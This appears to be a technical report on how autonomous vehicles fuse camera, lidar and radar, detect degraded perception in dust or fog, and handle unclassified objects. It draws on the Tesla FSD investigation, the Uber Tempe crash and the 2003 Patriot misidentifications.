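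Randomly dropping sensors during training prepares a network for a sensor that goes silent, as with a broken cable. But a lidar in dust still sends thousands of points, many of them from the dust. Builders should therefore also train on degraded data, and measure the network's performance with each sensor missing and with each one corrupted.

### Separate experts and a router

MoME has three experts, one for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. A router sends each object query to one of them, so the query for a distant person with few lidar points can go to the camera expert while the query for a nearby truck in the same scene goes to the expert that uses both.

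*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) adds a summary of the whole scene. During training, the network learns to match this summary to short texts about conditions such as weather and time of day. The router combines the summary with features from around the query's reference point, calculates a probability for each of three branches and picks the highest. In some of its training examples, one sensor's data is degraded or missing, and the right answer is the branch for the other sensor.

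In simulated fog on nuScenes, SARFusion scored 69.2, against 61.4 for CMT, the best of the other detectors compared. Its lead was smaller in simulated rain (69.7 against 66.5) and snow (64.8 against 63.5). The comparison leaves out MoME, which scored 68.5 in the fog test by Thai and colleagues, although the strength of the fog may have differed. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from routing, because Zhao and colleagues tested the network's components only on the standard validation data. There, the router and scene summary together raised the score from 70.7 for a single fused branch to 71.1. Training on degraded data could explain part of the advantage in fog.

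A router can also develop a favourite. Moughnieh, Ghaddar and colleagues (2026), in *ADM-Fusion*, trained one to weight sensors when estimating a vehicle's own movement. They added a penalty to the training error,

(1/*S*) Σ (*f*ₛ − 1/*S*)²,

where *S* is the number of sensors and *f*ₛ the average weight on sensor *s*. Without the penalty, the router relied too heavily on one sensor, and position drift rose from 2.64 to 3.29 per cent of the distance travelled. The penalty treats equal use as the ideal, though, which may be wrong for a site where one sensor is usually the best.

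The method assumes that at least one expert gets usable data and that the router can identify that expert. The router's only input is features, and corruption can make those misleading too. MoME did much worse with simulated lidar crosstalk than with no lidar at all, so it would probably have done better if its router had ignored the corrupted lidar.

### Reliability weights for each part of the view

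Mud may cover one corner of a camera image and leave the rest clear. Switching the whole camera off would waste the clear part, so some networks estimate reliability region by region. RAF adds a camera to an existing lidar-radar detector in this way:

1. Each training image gets one of three labels: clean, partly obscured or fully obscured.
2. The network learns to compare lidar-radar features with image features from the same place, so that the match is high in clean images and low in fully obscured ones.
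3. A small network learns to predict those match scores from the image alone, which gives a reliability *R* between 0 and 1 for each pixel of the feature map.
4. The detector multiplies the camera features by 0.2 + 0.8*R*, so a completely unreliable pixel keeps a fifth of its strength.

Park and colleagues tested RAF on K-Radar, a set of drives recorded in real weather, including fog, rain, sleet and snow. Across all conditions, RAF raised the lidar-radar detector L4DR's average precision for cars on the overhead grid from 77.5 to 82.0. The next table divides the results by the state of the camera image.

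| Input to the detector | Clean image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Camera added without weights | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| Camera added with RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

A fully obscured camera made the detector worse unless the detector had reliability weights. The weights needed their own training signal. When Park and colleagues trained them only to improve detection, the overall score was 76.4, compared with 78.6 for the version without weights.

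RAF's reliability labels come from comparing the camera with lidar and radar, so those two sensors must be accurate enough to judge the camera by. RAF does not estimate the reliability of the lidar or the radar, so it would not reduce the weight given to the lidar's returns from the dust front at 20 m. It processes 4.2 frames per second, compared with 5.4 for the detector without a camera. At RAF's rate, the site vehicle would travel 2.4 m between frames.

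Tao and colleagues estimate reliability for both camera and lidar. They damage the training data in known places and record the severity, and the network learns to predict a high variance *V* there. The fusion stage scales down each region by a factor exp(−η*V*), where η is a learned constant, and also shifts overall weight between the two sensors.

They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes with simulated faults. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. With both sensors corrupted, their method averaged 38.2, against 24.5 for TransFuser, an established network that uses attention between camera and lidar. The scores were 42.6 and 32.1 with only the camera corrupted, and 44.9 and 36.4 with only the lidar corrupted. The standard deviations over three runs were 5 to 7 points, so the size of these gains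 is uncertain.

The test faults came from the same catalogue as the training faults, although the routes and random seeds were new. One fault added false, dust-like points to the lidar data. It raised the predicted variance to 3.2 times its clean value but lowered the network's trust in the lidar by only 0.02, so any protection came mostly from the regional weights. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the regional weights cannot find reliable evidence when a signal is lost completely, and suggest combining them with a separate check on sensor health.

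### Repairing features before fusion

All these methods change how the network chooses between sensors. Thai and colleagues instead leave a trained detector as it is and add small networks that correct its features before they reach the fusion step. For camera features **C**, the corrected version is

**C**′ = **C** + *γR*(**C**),

where *R* here is the correction and *γ* a set of scale factors. All the factors start at zero, so the detector's output is initially unchanged. Training on artificially corrupted data then adjusts only the added parts.

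On KITTI-C, a driving dataset with simulated corruptions, the method raised the fog score of the detector Focals Conv-F from 45.1 to 60.3. The detector's average score over 20 corruptions rose from 73.7 to 77.0, with almost no change on clean data. The added parts took only 3.5 milliseconds per frame, so the method is an attractive upgrade for a system already in use. Even with the upgrade, the detector did much worse in fog than RoboFusion-L, a separately trained system that scored 85.5.

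Repair depends on the corrupted features still holding some evidence of the object. For MoME, it raised the score with lidar crosstalk only from 10.8 to 16.3, and the score with the lidar missing fell from 42.4 to 42.1. In the site vehicle's cloud, repair might strengthen the faint outline in the camera image, but it could not recreate a lidar echo too weak for the sensor to record.

The latest results use different measures, so the table shows what each remedy gained over its own baseline and not which is best.

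| Source | Test set | Corruption | Baseline | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | nuScenes | simulated fog | 61.4 (CMT) | 69.2 |
| Park and colleagues | K-Radar | real, all weather | 77.5 (L4DR) | 82.0 |
| Tao and colleagues | CARLA | simulated, both sensors | 24.5 (TransFuser) | 38.2 |
| Thai and colleagues | KITTI-C | simulated fog | 45.1 (Focals Conv-F) | 60.3 |

Only RAF's result comes from real weather, and simulated corruption may be a poor guide to performance on a real site. Real recordings are hard to compare because the roads and traffic change along with the weather. L4DR scored 89.7 in K-Radar's fog and 76.8 in its normal weather, but the fog itself is unlikely to have improved the score. Recordings of the same objects on the same haul road, with and without dust, would be more useful evidence for the site vehicle.

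### Vision-language models without a clear view

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Researchers have proposed using these models to describe traffic scenes and suggest manoeuvres. A remote operator might reasonably ask one what is inside a cloud, but the answer is useful only if the model indicates when the images are too obscured to tell.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models base their answers on the image. Using a new benchmark, DriveBench, they asked 12 models 20,498 questions about driving scenes under 17 conditions, including clean images, corrupted images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or the wording of the question, especially when the image was degraded or missing. For example, a model asked what the car ahead is doing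 can infer from the question that there is a car, and "driving forward" will often be correct.

Ordinary scoring can hide this. If the right answer to 80 per cent of questions is "keep going", a model that always gives that answer scores 80 per cent without using its input. Xie and colleagues also found that the models had some ability to recognise corrupted input, and suggest using it to make them more reliable.

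The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. A builder can easily repeat the basic test by sending the model a blank image with the usual question. If the model still describes a road and vehicles, its description of the cloud is not evidence of what is there. It would also be safer to ask the model how much of the scene is visible before asking what is in it, and to show the operator both answers.

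### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended this on X in August 2025, writing that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He has also argued that cameras and neural networks should be able to handle roads because roads are designed for human eyes and brains. Cameras capture the most detail, and a system with one kind of sensor has fewer conflicts to resolve.

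Zhou and colleagues state the opposing view that "no single sensor is reliable enough in all scenarios." Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves or light and measure distance directly, so they are largely unaffected by the darkness and glare that spoil a camera image. Fog or low sun can make several cameras fail together. Waymo's driverless taxis carry cameras, lidar and radar.

Musk is right that an extra sensor can make a system worse, but in the K-Radar tests that sensor was the camera. When the image was fully obscured, adding the camera without reliability weights cut L4DR's score from 59.0 to 55.6, and RAF's reliability weights removed that loss. The result is a good argument against careless fusion, but it doesn't support using cameras alone.

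The evidence on bad weather favours using several kinds of sensor together. When Park and colleagues added lidar to CRN, the camera-radar detector, its score on K-Radar rose from 41.5 to 66.4 across all conditions and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. Zhao and colleagues list results in simulated weather on nuScenes for detectors that use only one kind of sensor. Snow cut the score of DETR3D, which uses only cameras, from 34.7 to 5.1, but that of CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, fell only from 59.3 to 55.9. Fog cut DETR3D's score by about a fifth, to 27.9, and CenterPoint's by about a quarter, to 43.8.

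None of these tests included Tesla's software, which is trained on far more driving than the public datasets contain, so they cannot establish whether it is safe enough on ordinary roads. US regulators are investigating the software's performance in poor visibility. A camera-only vehicle could also maintain safety in fog by slowing down until it can stop within the distance it sees, provided that it detects how short that distance is.

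The case for radar is stronger for a vehicle that has to work in dust or smoke. A camera might detect the object in the example's cloud when the lidar cannot. But in a cloud three times as dense, the object's contrast would fall from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, while the radar echo would hardly change.

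## Detect that perception has degraded

Slowing down in dust or fog protects a vehicle only if its software detects the dust or fog. Degradation detection is how a system identifies that its own perception has become unreliable. The software rarely has a correct answer to compare its output with, so it has to monitor indirect signals, each of which misses some cases of degradation.

*FIRE-LIVWO* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coal-mine robot that detects when its perception has degraded. The robot works out its position from a lidar, a camera, a radar, an inertial unit and wheel sensors. It chooses which of these to use based on two detectors, one that monitors haze in the camera image and one that monitors the geometry of the lidar and radar points.

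### Image transmittance

The camera detector uses a standard model of how haze changes a picture:

*I* = *J* *t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*).

*I* is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, *J* is the brightness it would record in clean air, and *A* is the airlight, which is the light the cloud scatters into the lens. The transmittance *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through a distance *d* of cloud. The scattering coefficient *β* nearly equals the extinction coefficient in a cloud that absorbs little light.

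The camera measures only *I*, so the software needs another assumption to find *t*. Hu and colleagues use the dark channel prior, which holds that in ordinary photographs taken in clean air, nearly every small patch contains a pixel that is almost black in red, green or blue. For that pixel *J* is about 0, which leaves *t* = 1 − *I*/*A*. If the airlight in the site vehicle's cloud has a brightness of 200 and the darkest pixel on the object has a brightness of 155, the transmittance is 1 − 155/200, or about 22 per cent, which matches the loss over 15 m of this cloud.

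The robot averages *t* over a sample of pixels and declares visual degradation when the average is 0.4 or lower. This works when smoke fills the view, but an average responds late to a cloud ahead. While the site vehicle is 20 m away, the ground in front of it is clear. If the cloud covers 30 per cent of the pixels at *t* = 0.22 and the rest have *t* = 1, the average is 0.77. The cloud would have to fill more than three quarters of the image before the detector reacted. A builder should therefore calculate the score separately for the part of the image that shows the planned path.

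This detector can miss black smoke entirely. The smoke absorbs light and scatters little, so it darkens the picture, and the formula then gives a high transmittance. White walls and pale sky cause the opposite error because they contain no dark pixels. Transmittance also falls with distance. In a thin haze with 300 m visibility, a hill 200 m away has a transmittance of only 14 per cent, although the road is clearly visible. If the lidar or a map supplies the distance, the software can convert *t* into *β*, which describes the air whatever the distance to the background.

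### Lost and weakened lidar returns

On a mapped route, the software can predict which surface each laser beam should hit and how strong the echo should be. If 900 of 1,000 beams aimed at the road normally return from the expected distance and now only 200 do, something is probably blocking or absorbing the light. The total number of points is a much worse signal because dust also returns echoes, so 700 dust points could replace the 700 missing road points without changing the total.

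Weakened echoes give an earlier warning than lost ones. In the example's cloud, an echo from the road 5 m beyond the cloud's edge has 37 per cent of its normal strength, which may still be enough to detect. But a wet road also reflects less, so the weak echoes it returns after rain can be mistaken for a sign of thin dust. The method also fails where the map predicts no surface within range, as in an open yard, because beams normally return no echo there.

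### Poorly constrained geometry

A robot can find its position by matching lidar points to flat surfaces in its map. A point on a side wall shows how far the robot is from that wall but not how far along the tunnel it has travelled. In a long, smooth tunnel, the estimated position can therefore shift forwards or backwards with little change in the matching error.

The geometric detector measures this weakness from the matrix **H** = **J**ᵀ**WJ**. **J** describes how the distance from each point to its matched plane changes when the robot moves or turns, and **W** gives more weight to more accurate points. The eigenvalues of the translation part of **H** show how firmly the points fix the robot's position along three perpendicular directions. Hu and colleagues divide the largest eigenvalue by the smallest, do the same for rotation, and use the larger ratio as the score. A score of 40 or more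 counts as geometric degradation.

Suppose a scan has 1,000 equally accurate points on the side walls, 1,000 on the floor and roof, and 20 on surfaces that face along the tunnel. The eigenvalues are proportional to 1,000, 1,000 and 20, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is 50, which triggers the detector.

The ratio does not change when every group loses the same fraction of its points. With 40 points facing along the tunnel it would be 25, and it would still be 25 if smoke removed nine tenths of every group and left only four of those 40. Dust can even lower the ratio, which makes the position appear better fixed than before. If the software mistook 20 points on a drifting dust front for a wall across the tunnel, the ratio in the first example would fall from 50 to 25. A builder should set a minimum for the smallest eigenvalue as well as a limit on the ratio, although neither detects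 a false wall.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar scenes

If two sensors can normally detect the same things, disagreement between them is a useful sign of degraded perception. The software might record how often the lidar confirms a radar track within 30 m. If that share drops from 95 per cent to 20 per cent over a few seconds, at least one sensor has probably degraded. This check cannot work on an empty road, where there are no tracks to compare. It also misses cases where both sensors fail and still agree, as the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight did. The same happens when a camera and a lidar both find nothing in a cloud.

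A scene-level out-of-distribution score measures how far a whole image or scan lies from the training data, usually as a distance between lists of features. It can respond to conditions that nobody thought to list. However, it measures unfamiliarity rather than visibility, so freshly painted buildings could raise the score on a clear day. If the training data included many dusty scenes, a new one would score as familiar even if the camera could see only a few metres. Adding dusty images to the training set, which the previous section recommended for the detector, can therefore weaken this monitor. One remedy is to train the monitor separately, on images labelled with measured visibility.

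### The model's own confidence

An object detector's average confidence can rise when perception degrades, because the average includes only the objects it reports. Suppose a detector reports five nearby objects in clear air with confidence 0.95 and five distant ones with confidence 0.6, an average of 0.78. If a cloud then hides the distant objects, the average rises to 0.95 even though the detector now misses half the objects.

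The confidence score comes from the same image features as the detection, so if dust makes a heap of gravel look like an empty road, the wrong answer can still get a high score. Confidence can still help rank detections within one image, but a monitor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as another sensor, a map or a physical model of the air.

### Cloud, dirty window or broken sensor

Haze in an image can come from the air, the window or the camera. Each needs a different remedy, and several simple tests help tell them apart.

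| Test | Cloud | Dirty window | Broken sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle turns | The haze moves across the image | The blur stays on the same pixels | The fault stays on the same pixels or fills the image |
| Near and distant objects | Distant objects fade more | Both fade about equally | No consistent pattern |
| A second sensor of the same type | Similar loss | Usually clear | Usually clear |
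| Washing the window | No change | Improvement | No change |
| Successive readings | Change as the cloud moves | Fairly steady | May freeze, stop or leave the valid range |

Comparing contrast at two distances can also separate the effect of a cloud from that of a film of dirt on the window when both are present. Suppose the vehicle is inside the cloud, and two painted posts 5 m and 15 m away show 42 and 16 per cent of their normal contrast. The extra 10 m of air reduced the contrast by a factor of about 2.6, so the extinction coefficient is ln(2.6)/10, roughly 0.1 per metre. Five metres of that air would leave 61 per cent of the contrast. The camera measured 42 per cent at 5 m, so the window must be preserving about 70 per cent of the contrast that reaches it.

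None of these tests is conclusive alone. Uniform fog surrounding the vehicle, like dirt on a window, does not move across the image when the vehicle turns, and one splash of mud can cover two neighbouring windows. A frozen camera is easier to identify, because noise makes successive frames from a working camera differ slightly. The builder can leave a small piece of the vehicle's bodywork in a lidar's view. A working lidar with a clean window should always detect it, even in dense dust.

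The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, also distinguishes conditions that a vehicle can clear from those it cannot. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), defines "reduced visibility conditions" as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear". The letter gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may deal with.

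### Switching sensors, and switching back

In normal conditions the mine robot combines lidar, camera and inertial data. If the camera detector is triggered, the robot adds speed measurements from the radar and reduces or removes the weight on the camera. The radar measures how fast each point approaches, and the robot's own speed can be calculated from points on stationary surfaces. If the geometric detector is triggered, the robot adds its wheel speed, which constrains the position estimate along the direction in which the lidar match can slide. If both detectors are triggered, the robot adds both radar and wheel speed measurements.

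Hu and colleagues drove the robot at 0.3 m/s through a smoky tunnel and then two tunnels with few distinct features, about 280 m in all. They measured its position error at 20 surveyed points.

| Sensors added to lidar, camera and inertial unit | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 23.96 m |
| Radar | 15.42 m |
| Wheel speed | failed in the smoke |
| Radar and wheel speed, with switching | 5.68 m |

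Three established systems finished with errors of 17.2 to 45.5 m, and a fourth failed in the smoke. The best result is a large improvement, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the detectors. No version in the comparison used all the sensors all the time, so the extra sensors might account for most of the gain. Oddly, the version with wheel speed failed while the version without it finished. Only one result is reported per version, so chance could have played a part.

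The robot's geometric score was 34.7 at 10 m along the route and 36.7 at 20 m, well inside the smoke. It later reached 114.2 in the featureless tunnel. The score may have changed little in the smoke because, as described above, it can miss an even loss of points.

Each detector has a single threshold, so it can switch rapidly when its score stays near that value. In the thinning smoke 35 m along the route, the camera score was 0.40, exactly the threshold. If random noise puts each frame above or below the threshold with equal probability, a robot that processes 10 frames per second will switch about five times a second. Each switch can shift the position estimate, and a remote operator would see a flickering warning.

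Using separate entry and exit thresholds, called hysteresis, prevents this. The robot could stop relying on the camera at 0.40 and start again only at 0.55. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, a score hovering around 0.40 would have to jump by five standard deviations to trigger the return, which happens by chance in about one frame in 3.5 million. The robot should stop relying on the camera quickly, because a late switch leaves it using bad data. It can also wait until the score has stayed above 0.55 for a second or two before switching back, since a late return only reduces accuracy or speed somewhat.

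The published account leaves the robot's actual switching points uncertain. Hu and colleagues write that the score fell below 0.40 at 10 m, but their figure gives 0.66 there. They also report that the robot started using the camera again at 53 m, where the score was again 0.66, although their stated rule would allow it soon after 35 m. Anyone who copies the design should test its timing first. During a one-second delay, the mine robot travels 0.3 m, but the site vehicle would travel 10 m.

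*Ultra-Fusion* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks individual measurements and gives less weight to those that look unreliable, instead of switching whole modes. One blurred part of an image therefore need not disable the camera. But the system uses no radar, so in dense smoke it might have only wheel, inertial and satellite data left. A few fixed modes are also easier to test and to explain to an operator than thousands of changing weights. A sensible compromise for a site vehicle would be to adjust weights gradually within a few named modes.

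### Free space and space that nobody observed

An object detector can return the same empty list when the road is empty and when dust blocks its view. The planner therefore needs a second output that shows which areas the sensors could observe.

An occupancy grid can hold this information. It divides the ground into cells, and every laser beam updates the cells along its path. A beam that hits a surface at 20 m is evidence that the cells before 20 m are free and that the cell at 20 m is occupied. It provides no evidence about the cells beyond, which should stay "not observed". Beams that return nothing are dangerous because some software treats them as proof that the whole path is free up to the lidar's maximum range, but a dark object behind dust can also produce no return.

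For the site vehicle, a missing lidar return should mark grid cells as empty only up to 26.6 m, the lowest earlier estimate of the lidar's range for a dark object. The radar echo is at 35 m, beyond the range where the lidar can mark cells as empty.

A grid that stores probabilities can apply the same principle gradually. After a beam finds nothing in a cell, the software multiplies the odds that the cell is occupied by

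P(no return | occupied) / P(no return | empty).

If the lidar detects only 5 per cent of objects in the cloud, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, and gives a false return from 1 per cent of empty cells, one miss multiplies the odds that a cell is occupied by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. A single miss is therefore very weak evidence that the cell is empty.

Repeated misses can still mislead the software. If a cell starts with a 50 per cent probability of containing an object, 100 misses in the cloud would reduce that probability to under 2 per cent, and a lidar that scans ten times a second collects that many in 10 seconds. The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but the same dust causes all of them. The software should therefore limit how much repeated misses from one position can change a cell's probability.

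A cell that was observed to be free also becomes uncertain over time. A person walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 7.5 m in 5 seconds, so observations near a hidden area should expire within seconds, and the cell should then return to "not observed".

### The US investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. When Tesla began to drop radar, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to cars as a software update. This system is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

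On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024), of about 2.4 million cars. Four cars had crashed with FSD engaged after entering sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury.

The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had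 never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report in June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

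The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the evaluation. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's opening notice for EA26002, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and adds six recent incidents that may be related. It raises concerns about both Tesla's original detector and the updated version.

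NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests and sets a deadline of 12 August. The agency asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, how it recognises the others, and what confidence value triggers an alert. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurant after it first appears, and how long after that it issues the alert and disengages. It requests performance figures for fog, smoke and glare, and the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks about changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

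One request concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of using only cameras. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, so the document is not yet public evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

Tesla maintains, as Musk has argued, that its cameras work better without radar. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. It has also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and NHTSA has asked it to justify this and other public statements. Tesla also says that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to a Reuters report relayed in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. That defence is weaker if the driver gets no useful warning,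 although drivers can often see fog or glare without one.

Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These averages cover all conditions and probably reflect mostly clear weather, so they don't show how safe FSD is in poor visibility. The nine crashes can't be turned into a rate either, because nobody has published how far FSD has driven in fog, dust or glare or how often its detector worked. They do show what the failure looked like, and the agency has not yet decided whether it is a defect.

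Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that version 15 began reaching early-access drivers in November 2026, and that Tesla says it improves speed handling in inclement weather. Tesla's reply to the July letter does not appear to be public, and there is no sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

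## Handle an object that the system cannot classify

A vehicle can detect an object in clean air, with all its sensors working, and still hit it because the software cannot classify the object. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an experimental Uber car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the software's record of the last ten seconds. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

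### What the software did in Tempe

Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 m away and moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). All the later labels came from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
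| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's lane, in its path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It usually treated the object as stationary until the object had kept the same label long enough for the software to build a new history. The software also used the label to predict movement. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, but it predicted no movement for an object labelled "other" and ignored that object unless it was directly in the car's path.

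None of these predictions fitted a person walking across the road. The label "pedestrian" would have only partly fixed this, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could have predicted her crossing from her measured speed, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then held back braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

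Those limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a build-up of 5 m/s² per second. Within them, a car at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop. The Uber car was that far from the point of impact about 2.3 seconds before the collision, so it had tracked the woman for more than three seconds while it could still have stopped. It lost that time because of how the software handled an object whose label kept changing. Even 1.2 seconds before the collision, immediate braking with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 37 km/h.

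The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off in automated mode. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the rest, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

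After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* relays Uber's claim that, when run on the sensor data from the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian from 88 m and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, and the new version contained other changes, so the test does not show how much either of the two changes above would have helped.

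### Rules for an unknown-object state

The Tempe software could label an object as unknown, but it then made an assumption that caused the object to seem harmless. A system needs specific rules for tracking unknown objects, predicting their behavior and responding to them.

The system should keep an object's track when its label changes, because measuring speed accurately takes time. If a lidar locates an object with an error of 0.1 m, two positions 0.1 s apart give a speed with an error of √2 × 0.1 m / 0.1 s, or 1.4 m/s, about walking pace. Two positions one second apart reduce the error to 0.14 m/s. Software that discards the track whenever the label changes therefore has trouble distinguishing a walking person from a post. It is better to store the label in the track as a set of probabilities, one for each class, and update them with new readings.

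The prediction should start from the object's measured motion and add the most dangerous plausible movement. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with an "existence region", which covers everywhere the object could be, given its position, speed and maximum acceleration *a*. After a time *t*, the object lies within *at*²/2 of the point where its present motion would take it. The vehicle is at risk of collision if the region overlaps the vehicle's position at any moment before the vehicle could stop.

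Suppose the site vehicle's radar echo came from 4 m to one side of the route. Software that assumed the object was stationary would ignore it, as Uber's did. But a person walking at 1.5 m/s could cover 5 m in the 3.5 seconds before the vehicle arrived, enough to reach the route. The builder has to limit how fast an unknown object could plausibly move, or every unknown object would block every route. On a work site, reasonable limits are a person's running speed and the speed limit for machines.

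The software should estimate whether something is solid separately from what type of object it is. The lidar return at 20 m is probably dust, and the radar echo at 35 m is probably solid, but neither has a class. If "dust" is a label in the same list as "person" and "pallet", doubt about the type of object can make the software less certain that any object is there. A dust filter that deletes weak points has the opposite fault, because it treats them as not solid before better evidence arrives.

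The software should also record which observation would resolve the uncertainty and when the sensors are likely to make it. Without this information, the planner cannot determine whether it is worth slowing down to gain another second.

Finally, the system needs explicit conditions for ending the "unknown" state. A sensible rule is to end it when one class has kept a high probability for about a second, with support from at least two kinds of sensor that can detect the object at that range. The state can also end if a sensor that would detect a solid object repeatedly finds open ground in its place. It should not end just because time has passed, or because an echo has vanished while the cloud still hides the spot. Changing "unknown" to "person" should take less evidence than changing it to "pallet", because a wrong "pallet" label is far more dangerous than a wrong "person" label.

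### Identity categories in air defence

Military air tracking has had a status for unidentified objects for decades. NATO forces give each track a standard identity. "Pending" means nobody has evaluated the track yet, while "unknown" means an evaluation did not identify it. "Assumed friend" and "suspect" are judgements based on behaviour or origin, made when the track has not been firmly identified. The other identities are friend, neutral and hostile.

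A builder could usefully copy the distinction that military displays make between pending and unknown objects. A pending object, such as one with only two radar echoes, needs more readings, whereas an unknown object with fifty good readings and no matching class probably needs a different sensor or a person's judgement. Military displays also record an object's identity separately from its type, such as aircraft or missile.

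Even with these categories, software misidentified friendly aircraft in 2003, which led to attacks on them. On 23 March, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria, meant to cover many such missiles from around the world, were broad enough to fit the Tornado's flight path.

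The battery sent an electronic identification request, got no reply, and took this as consistent with a missile. The board thought a fault had probably silenced the jet's transponder, so the missing reply was weak evidence, much like a missing lidar return from inside a cloud. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

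On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to cause deaths.

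Uber's car in Tempe did too little about an object labelled "other", while the Patriot crew in Iraq overreacted to one labelled "missile". Each label implied how the object would behave, and tracking the object for longer could have corrected that assumption. Waiting is harder for a missile crew, which may be under attack, than for a site vehicle, which can slow down while it collects more readings.

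### The echo at 35 m

When the site vehicle's radar first detects the echo, the echo's track should read "unknown, probably solid, 35 m ahead, in the path". Five observations could add to this description. The times below assume the vehicle stays at 10 m/s.

| Observation | What it could establish | Timing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Later lidar return | A solid surface at the radar's distance | After 1.3 s, or 2.4 s if the cloud weakens the laser twice as much as visible light |
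| Doppler speed from radar | Whether the source is moving towards or away from the vehicle | At once, but a person crossing at a right angle looks stationary |
| Heat | A warm body or engine | At once if infrared gets through the cloud, but a cold reading rules out little |
| Persistence | Whether the echo comes 1 m closer every tenth of a second, as a fixed object would | Within about 0.3 s, but a reflection from a nearby wall can also persist |
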